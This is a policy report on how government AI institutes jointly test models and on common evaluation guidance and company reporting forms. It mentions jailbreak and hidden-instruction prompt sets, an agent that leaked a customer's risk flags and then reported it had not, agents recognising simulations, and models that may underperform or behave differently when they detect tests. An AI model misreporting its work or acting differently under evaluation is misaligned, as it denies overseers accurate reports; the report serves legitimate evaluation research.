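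## Joint tests by government AI institutes

The EU's AI Office also works with government institutes in nine countries through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). In three joint exercises, members tested the same AI models and compared their methods to learn why testers get different results, not to establish whether any model was safe. The exercises therefore provide unusually direct evidence on whether findings from different countries are comparable.

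### Membership and the change of name

The other members are the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The plan dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed a statement on cooperation. Italy and Germany signed it and were potential members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In September, however, the US government announced that Kenya would be the last member for now.

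The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. The U.S. Department of Commerce hoped the Network would help avoid a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, set four priorities in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members committed to very little, saying only that their work "may include" joint tests and the sharing of national results, "as appropriate".

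The international network of government AI institutes dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The official reason, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the science of evaluation has to keep pace with the technology. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, cite a draft document that described a "re-focus" of priorities. The American and British institutes had already removed the word from their names.

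The emphasis did change. The 2024 mission statement was largely about understanding and reducing risks, whereas the British announcement focused on measurement, public trust and the adoption of AI. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, wants the Network's practices to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The new name probably made little difference to the joint exercises, because they had concentrated on methods from the start.

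### One model, three sets of scores

For the pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and the institutes did not need permission from its developer, Meta. They used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and three public tests. One test had school maths problems, and another had questions about a text, some of which had no answer in the text. The third measured performance in fourteen languages.

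The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores for the first two tests:

| Institute | School maths | Questions about a text |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

In the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 percentage points below the American one. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, which means that more than half of the apparent mistakes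 had come from the test set-up.

The differences in the other test were deliberate. Britain and Singapore both gave the model basic instructions, but Singapore added four examples and Britain gave none. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The model scored more than nine points higher with the American approach than with the British one. Both scores are valid, because the British result is closer to what a casual user would get and the American one to what a determined user could get. The Network suggested reporting a range of scores across different approaches.

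Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English even when the question was not, which may have widened the gap.

Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and the Network acknowledged at the time that the maths and text tests were probably too easy to reveal much about it. The pilot is still useful because it isolated errors that can occur with any model.

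### Safety in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. The main part examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

The teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, although some languages had only part of the set.

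Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages. Another AI model then graded whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and people who knew the language graded it again. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, including widely used ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, but none by more than about 10 to 15%. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, English surprisingly scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

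Some of these differences clearly came from the models. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points on the same category of prompts. The teams also looked at cases where a model's English response and its response in another language received different grades. In over 80% of these cases, the responses themselves differed materially, so the graders' subjectivity was not the main cause.

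The effect of language is hard to separate from the effect of translation. English names in a translated prompt can leave it an odd mix of two languages, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom readers elsewhere would not know. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that machine translation kept switching to Mandarin. The team adapted the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts about malicious uses of AI no longer described anything malicious. Another team could use the same Cantonese prompts, apply Hong Kong's laws and get a different score.

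The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test would require. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, and the human grader rejected it. Disagreement was higher in Japanese than in Telugu, even though Japanese has far more machine-readable text, so a ministry cannot assume that an automated grader will be reliable in a language just because it has a lot of such text.

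Human grades also have weaknesses. Most languages had few graders, who sometimes gave a different grade when they saw a response again. The published scores come from a single run in each language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which Britain ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 tasks in English and Korean and each of 13,000 prompts from a French test. The summary for the Paris meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no scores for this part. The main lesson was that the members, having agreed on prompts and software beforehand, spent less time than in the pilot working out why their results differed.

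### Agents, fraud and leaked information

The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan a series of steps and use tools such as email or a web browser to carry them out. The Network published the first results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States, although the cybersecurity part used test software written by the American institute.

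Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, one open-weight and one closed, each attempted 156 tasks once in each of nine languages, or about 2,800 runs in all. Hindi joined the list, while Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The tools were simulations, so no agent could move real money or send a real email. The tasks were of three kinds:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
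- The user made a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The agent passed if the hidden instruction did not succeed.
- The user made a harmless request that was ambiguous or carried a hidden risk, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it completed the task safely or asked for clarification.

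Human graders passed the closed model, Model A, on an average of 46% of tasks (33% to 57% depending on the language). The open model, Model B, averaged 23% (14% to 35%). The best results for any category in the previous exercise were around 99%, which suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail a harmless task either by leaking a password or by being unable to use the tools, and the pass rate did not distinguish between the two. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A minister who read only that agents failed more than half of a safety test might overestimate the danger.

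Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of Model A, and there was no consistent pattern across languages. Translation was again part of the problem, because the teams had to translate the tools' program code as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the corresponding tool, the tool could fail, which would lower the score for that language even if the model understood it perfectly. Other problems came from the models, such as one that answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time.

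Two AI models also graded the agents. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, more often than in the multilingual exercise. In one task, the AI graders classified a user's request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so testers cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

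Some agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and urging responsible use. It is hard to tell from such a run how the agent would behave with real tools.

Members also varied the test. Korea ran Model A at eleven levels of "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also tested other models and found that larger ones generally passed more often, with one unexplained exception. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation.

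### What changed the hacking scores

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part of the third exercise. They tested two open-weight models, E and F, as agents on two public sets of practice puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer system. One set has 79 puzzles, and the other has 40 at a professional level. The agents normally had ten attempts at each puzzle.

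Under standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier set and Model F in 56.5%. On the harder set the figures were 10.5% and 8.2%. The choice of puzzles therefore mattered far more than the choice of model. The testers then changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| More random output | Model E did worse; Model F hardly changed |
| Twice as much text allowed per attempt | Almost no extra successes |
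| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
| One software tool removed | Little effect, as agents found workarounds |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

The settings still matter, partly because a more capable model might make better use of the extra text. Removing one of the tools also made testing much more expensive. Model E then used about 13 times as much text on the easier puzzles, and Model F about 120 times as much. Testers usually pay by the amount of text a model processes, so a small institute could spend its budget on a badly configured test and get roughly the same score.

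Even the published accounts of the exercise differ. In the full report, Model E became less successful as randomness increased, but in the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it was Model F. An official who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

How testers count successes can also change a score, as in the example of the two ministries. On the easier set, Model E had mixed results on 49% of the puzzles, solving them in some attempts but not in others, and Model F had mixed results on 57%. Counting a puzzle as solved after any single success would have raised both scores considerably.

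Many failures had little to do with the agents' skill. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both agents failed all ten times. The test computer could not download a file they needed, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. A stronger agent might have found a way around some of these faults. But before a government takes reassurance from a low hacking score, it should ask whether anyone checked that the puzzles could be solved.

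### Korea and Singapore compare results in 2026

The Network does not appear to have held a fourth exercise for all its members in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul, where members discussed their first written guidance and planned further work on agents, but it mentions no new joint test. Two members continued testing together, though.

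The Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. In the first round, each institute ran three models through the same 11 scenarios ten times, making 660 runs in all. An AI model graded each run against a list of yes-or-no conditions, and people checked a tenth of the runs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in Singapore's tests the best model completed 39% of its runs correctly and without a leak, compared with only 8% in Korea's. Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order. They attributed the difference in scores to the test set-up and to the software that connected the models to their tools.

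They then revised the test and repeated it with 12 scenarios, six from each country. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic* Scenarios, give the results. The two institutes used the same models, grading criteria and AI grader, but each built its own testing software. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe was as follows:

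| Model | Singapore's scenarios: run by Singapore / Korea | Korea's scenarios: run by Singapore / Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% / 15.0% | 21.4% / 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% / 35.0% | 36.4% / 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% / 26.7% | 19.2% / 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues emphasise that the scores still differed after the institutes tried to align their tests. But five of the six pairs are within five points of each other, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 60 runs per institute. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the results differed on competence rather than safety. Model B handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but it fully completed the task in 35 of Singapore's and only 21 of Korea's.

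This is encouraging for comparability, but it does not prove that the alignment worked, because the institutes had also changed the models and some of the scenarios since the first round. The work also took two well-staffed institutes months of cooperation.

The test also showed why completing a task and handling data safely need separate scores. In one scenario, an agent had to copy software settings from a private project to a public one. Models A and B met every condition for doing the job correctly, but almost every run broke at least one safety condition. In a refund scenario, an agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, revealed them to the customer, and then reported that it had not, so a tester who read only its final report would have missed the leak.

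Singapore has also tested with countries outside the Network. Participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries looked for data leaks in AI apps in English and regional languages, and found inadequate protection across languages, according to a summary published with the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists partners that include institutes in Brunei, Cambodia, India and Indonesia, and Concordia AI from China.

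### Who can use the results

Kenya is the Network's only African member, and the Network has no Latin American members. Membership allowed Kenya to contribute fraud tasks to the exercises and its researchers to help analyse the results. India does not belong to the Network, so other countries' institutes had to find the Hindi and Telugu speakers. China is not a member either, so the institutes have no common procedure with the other main producer of frontier models. Singapore's regional work is a partial substitute, but it covers a narrower subject.

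The exercises also provide little evidence about the newest models. Most of the models tested had open weights, so the institutes could test them without a developer's cooperation, but the most capable models are usually closed. Each government has to make its own arrangements to get access to those before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The Network's mission statement gives other members no right to take part in such tests or see the results.

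The results are also not binding, so a developer whose model scores poorly in a joint exercise does not have to change anything. The AI Office can, however, apply what it learned when it enforces the AI Act. The Network warned in Paris that its tests should not be taken as evidence that a model was either unsafe or fit for release.

The reports also offer little help to a ministry choosing between products. The multilingual report names the two models tested but does not identify which model received which score, and the reports on agents do not name their models at all. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the purpose was to improve methods, not to rank models. Anonymity may also make it easier for governments to work together when some have developers to protect.

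For poorer states, the test materials are more useful than the scores. The multilingual prompts are public, and Singapore has published its tasks and software for testing data leaks. A government outside the Network could translate the prompts and run them on an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It would still need people to adapt the prompts to local law and customs, check the software and grade the answers. Even Australia drew on five research groups and companies for the multilingual exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

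## The common guide to AI evaluation

The joint tests showed that two competent teams can easily get different scores from the same model. In February 2026 the Network's members began to set out how evaluators should work, publishing a list of principles and open questions. In July they published a 20-page guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The guide is voluntary and aimed at third-party evaluators who run existing tests. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers.

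### Eight principles and five open questions

The members discussed the principles at their San Diego meeting in December 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for before running it
- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
- decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly
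- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures

Few testers would object to any of these. The difficulties lie in the questions that remain open. Members and companies discussed whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also asked what evaluators with little money should do first, how much they should publish, and how flexible report templates should be. Another question was how to test whole AI systems, as the UN panel recommends, and not only the models inside them.

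Much of the common method comes from the United States. Two weeks before the principles appeared, the American institute released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March and said the draft drew on the institute's work with leading American AI organisations. NIST later noted that the Network's consensus reflected many of the institute's own efforts. The July guide cites the draft throughout and bases its principles of test design on it. Starting from an existing text probably saved the members months, but it also gave the United States a large influence over the method.

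### Deciding what to measure

Suppose a government hires an evaluator to test whether a new model would help criminals find flaws in banking software. Under the Network's guide, the evaluator first records the purpose of the test, because every later choice depends on it. If the government wants to warn its banks, it needs to know the best the model can do, but if it wants to buy the model for its own programmers, typical performance matters more.

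The evaluator then defines the ability to be measured. "Hacking skill" is too broad, while "finding known types of flaw in short pieces of code" is narrow enough to limit the conclusions people can draw. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately, because a single score does not show which part caused a failure. A model may be unable to read the programming language, or it may read the code well but miss the flaw.

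The next step is to check construct validity. The evaluator should explain how the tasks relate to real cases, compare the test with similar ones and discuss its limits. A multiple-choice quiz on security terms would be a poor test here, since a model could know every term and still overlook a flaw. This step relies on judgement, so two institutes could follow the guide and choose different tests. But each would have to write down its reasons, so a ministry that read both reports could see that the scores measured different things.

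Evaluators usually look first at public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They should avoid saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. Benchmarks can become saturated quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the newly launched model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. ExploitBench could not show whether a later model is more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra, though it could still show that a weaker model lacks the hacking skills it tests.

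A benchmark can also be contaminated, which means that its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Keeping them private reduces this risk, but private tests are often small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's models predict the outcomes of biological experiments. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A model is unlikely to have memorised them, but each result makes up nearly 5% of the test. NIST has begun testing models on unseen data, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

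### Uniform grading and adjustable prompts

The evaluator then fixes the protocol, which sets out the questions, the prompt wording, the model's settings, the number of attempts and the grading method. The guide's glossary also recommends preregistration, in which researchers agree on the experiments and draft the report before they start work on the model.

The guide's most important distinction is between grading answers and producing them. The same graders should always apply the same criteria to every model. Otherwise, a difference between two scores may come from the grading. Prompts and settings may need to differ between models, because instructions that suit one can confuse another. If both received the same instructions, a test of what each model can do at its best would understate the confused model's ability.

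*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. An earlier study had chosen five questions for this purpose because they worked well with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues compared these with questions chosen separately for each of four newer models. The old questions worked about as well for GPT-5.4 but understated the ability of the other three. The researchers concluded that nobody can tell in advance which models a fixed set of questions will suit.

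However, adjusting the prompts makes scores harder to compare. If one institute spends a month improving its prompts and another spends a day, the first will probably report a higher score for the same model. Differences in staff and money between institutes could then look like differences between models. The Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, so a reader can see how much work went into a score. But the record does not show what the second institute would have found with the same effort. Evaluators could report two scores, one with a common prompt and one after a fixed amount of tuning, but this would cost more.

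### Elicitation, running and debugging

Elicitation is mostly trial and error. The evaluator rewrites instructions, changes the format or lets the model reason for longer, and keeps what works. If the evaluator uses the same questions to choose the prompts and to calculate the final score, the score will be too high, because the prompts will fit those particular questions. The guide calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score.

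A 200-question benchmark would then leave only 40 to 60 questions for the final score. The Network adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. It gives no minimum size for the final set.

The evaluator also has to record which safeguards were active, because the same model can produce reassuring or alarming results depending on them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of an OpenAI system that shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. In one test, which asked for help evading biological screening, versions with full safeguards always refused, while an early version without the external filters rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time.

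Companies that host the same open-weight model may run it in a compressed form that performs worse. A model can also give different answers to the same question even when its randomness setting is zero. The Network therefore advises evaluators to record the provider and exact version, try each question several times, and keep full records of what the model and any AI grader wrote. It also advises starting with a small trial run, which can find faults with little effort.

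Debugging continues throughout the work. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures, to check whether the model misunderstood the task or refused it. They should also check high scores, because models sometimes find the answers online or in files the testers left behind.

The guide also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This helps evaluators find a broken set-up, but it could weaken their independence. If they look hard for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's, they will miss mistakes that make the scores match. They can reduce this risk by reading as many transcripts when the scores match as when they differ.

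### When two scores differ

Suppose two institutes test the same model. Each draws its own random sample of 200 questions from a large pool, and the model tries each question once. The first institute reports a score of 70% and the second 62%. The difference might come from how they ran the test, or one institute might have drawn easier questions by chance.

The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For the gap between these two scores, it is:

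√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so it runs from −1 to 17 points and includes zero. If the two tests were equivalent, chance would still produce a gap of at least 8 points about one time in eleven. The institutes therefore have little reason to think they did anything differently.

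With 800 questions each, the standard error would be half as large, and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand. Since the model is the same, the institutes should then look for a difference in prompts, settings, safeguards or grading. The guide's rule of thumb is to keep 20 to 30% of a benchmark for the final score, so 800 questions would require a benchmark of about 2,700 to 4,000.

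They could also learn more from 200 questions by using the same ones, because neither would then have an easier set. The precision would depend on how often the two results differed on individual questions. In the table, the scores are always 70% and 62%:

| Design | Standard error of the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate questions each | 4.7 points | −1 to 17 points |
| 800 separate questions each | 2.4 points | 3 to 13 points |
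| 200 shared questions, different results on 40 | 3.1 points | 2 to 14 points |
| 200 shared questions, different results on 80 | 4.4 points | −1 to 17 points |

In the third row, the model solved 28 questions only in the first institute's test and 12 only in the second's. The differences fairly consistently favor the first test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the last row the numbers are 48 and 32, and using the same questions in both tests hardly helps to distinguish a real difference from chance.

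All these figures estimate how the model would do on similar questions in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call this "generalized accuracy" and distinguish it from "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in the test. Benchmark accuracy has a smaller margin of error because it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the testers' choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A government that wants to know how well a model can hack in general, and not just how well it solves 200 particular puzzles, needs generalized accuracy with its wider margin of error.

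Adding more questions does not remove a gap caused by different graders. Suppose the model answered 140 of 200 questions correctly in both tests, but the second institute's AI grader rejected 16 correct answers because of unusual wording, lowering the second score to 62%. With 800 questions, the same rate of error would still produce a gap of 8 points, but the smaller standard error would make the institutes more confident that the gap was real. To find the cause, they could have both graders mark both sets of answers and ask people to check a sample. AI graders in the joint exercises disagreed with people at least this often in several languages, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

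The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. A score of 83 out of 100, for example, has an interval of 74 to 89%. The institute warns against concluding that a model scoring 87 is better than one scoring 83, since their intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a real difference, though. If two models each answered 400 separate questions and scored 70% and 62%, their intervals would overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference would be about 1 to 15 points, which excludes zero. A small ministry can do this calculation itself if both reports give the number of questions and attempts.

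### Models that recognise tests

Many models can recognise a test, and they might then underperform on purpose or follow rules they would otherwise break. Two institutes could therefore use the same questions and graders, get the same score and both be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Li and colleagues, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older ones. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results do not show how often models consider unprompted whether an interaction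 is a test.

The Network's guide tells evaluators to report when a model mentions that it is being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) supports that warning with evidence from six open-weight models. Every model's internal activity differed between test prompts and real conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that it recognised a test. Part of the internal difference may reflect the style of the prompts, since exam questions do not read like ordinary chat. Even so, an evaluator who only counts mentions could miss most cases in which a model recognises a test.

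Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values bias their answers, began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation. The measured bias fell greatly in almost all the models tested this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results from other studies. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while in another it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect may depend on the model and on what the test measures, so testers cannot apply a standard correction.

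Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because its outputs so often mentioned being in a test. A government reading such a report gets no answer, which is better than false reassurance. Li and colleagues suggest publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Their software works with tests built for Inspect, one of the platforms from the joint exercises, so the institutes could adopt it fairly easily. When two scores conflict, it would help them find out whether one came from a test that was easier to recognise.

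### What the guide leaves out

The guide is mainly about tests of what a model can do when it answers questions. Many of the things that governments want to know require other methods:

| Question | Method | In the guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model answer expert questions about viruses? | Automated capability test | Yes |
| Can it help an untrained person do laboratory work? | Study with human participants | No |
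| Can it break into a network on its own? | Agent test | Out of scope, but many of the practices apply |
| Do its safeguards hold against determined users? | Safeguard test | No |
| How likely is it to deceive people or ignore limits? | Propensity test | No |

The most worrying risks are mainly in the lower rows. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were agents, and the incident raised questions about what they were inclined to do as well as what they could do. A government could commission a test that follows the guide perfectly and still learn little about whether a similar incident might happen again.

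The Network had a practical reason to start with automated tests, since they are likely to be among the first that a new evaluator runs. Many of the guide's warnings, such as the one against tuning prompts on the final questions, also apply to agents. The guide refers readers to other documents, including METR's protocol for agents, for some of the methods it does not cover. The UK AI Security Institute says the Network's members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

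The guide also leaves out how to interpret results. NIST's draft has a section on analysing and reporting them, but the Network's guide covers little of what comes after the test. An evaluator can learn from it how to produce a score of 62% properly, but the ministry that receives the score still does not know whether it is a reason to act. The guide could have explained what kinds of conclusion a score can support, although no technical guide can settle how much risk a country should accept.

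An average score can also hide the failures that matter most. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 frontier models, points out that two agents can both succeed 70% of the time but fail in different ways. One may always fail at the same tasks, so its users can plan for the failures, while the other may fail at different tasks each time. An accuracy score also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly, and they asked NIST to make reliability a standard aim of evaluation. The Network's guide mentions worst-case statistics as an option for assessing risk but does not require them.

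Evaluators who need to build their own tests will also have to look elsewhere. In August 2026 NIST published a draft four-stage method for building them, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). It could help a country whose main language has no good public benchmark.

### Who can follow the guide

Anyone can read the guide, and the software it recommends, Inspect and Moonshot, comes with many public tests, so a small institute could run a basic evaluation without designing one. Following all the advice costs more because it requires repeated attempts, careful tuning and people to check the AI grader. The Network says it does not know which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. France's institute, INESIA, has suggested working out which results would change a decision, then starting with a light test and going further only if that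 test finds something. A ministry that would reject a product after a single serious failure could save a lot of money this way.

Evaluators can be as short of time as of money. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after it got access. It received updated versions a week later and had another week to finish its report. An evaluator without ready-made tests and experienced staff could hardly do thorough elicitation on that schedule.

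States outside the Network face a further obstacle. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should keep a large share of their test questions private to prevent contamination, and should share details of methods for bypassing safeguards only with trusted bodies, such as the developers or the Network's members. These precautions are sensible, but two institutes can often compare their results more precisely if they use the same questions. A government without access to the private questions could ask a member to run the test on its behalf, but it would have no way to check the score.

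## Standard forms for company reports and AI incidents

Testing a model well takes skilled staff, time and often the developer's permission. A government can get some comparable evidence with less effort if the people who already hold the facts all answer the same questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has designed two voluntary forms, one for companies to describe how they manage AI risks and one for anyone to report harm from AI. The European Union has forms for serious incidents that some companies must report by law.

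### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In May 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct listing 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in Paris in February 2025.

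Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe the original version, which had 39 questions in seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and keeping information secure
- publishing information about AI systems
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- investing in safety research
- using AI for wider human benefit

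The OECD publishes every report in full. Organisations filed 25 in 2025 and another 35 by 30 November 2026:

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |

The French reports are probably due in part to the launch of a revised version in Paris in May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. The OECD (2026) announced at the time that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI, a leading French developer, had not.

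Few of the respondents build frontier models. The respondents include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Neither Meta nor xAI is on the list, and no report comes from China, Africa or Latin America. Only organisations in certain countries may take part, mainly OECD members and other countries that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

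### Two companies' answers to the same questions

OpenAI and Anthropic filed their first reports on the same day in April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contain these answers to two of the questions:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How do you test whether a model is fit to move beyond development? | Five paragraphs on its testing, with figures for one model | One sentence that refers readers to a section of its website |
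| Do you use incident reports to help identify risks? | Yes | Yes |

In its first answer, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before release, and that it had worked with the American and British institutes. Anthropic may have tested as much, but a ministry would have to find the details on Anthropic's website, which the company can change after filing the report. The answers to the second question are easy to compare but reveal little, because a company that investigates every incident report and one that occasionally skims them could both answer yes.

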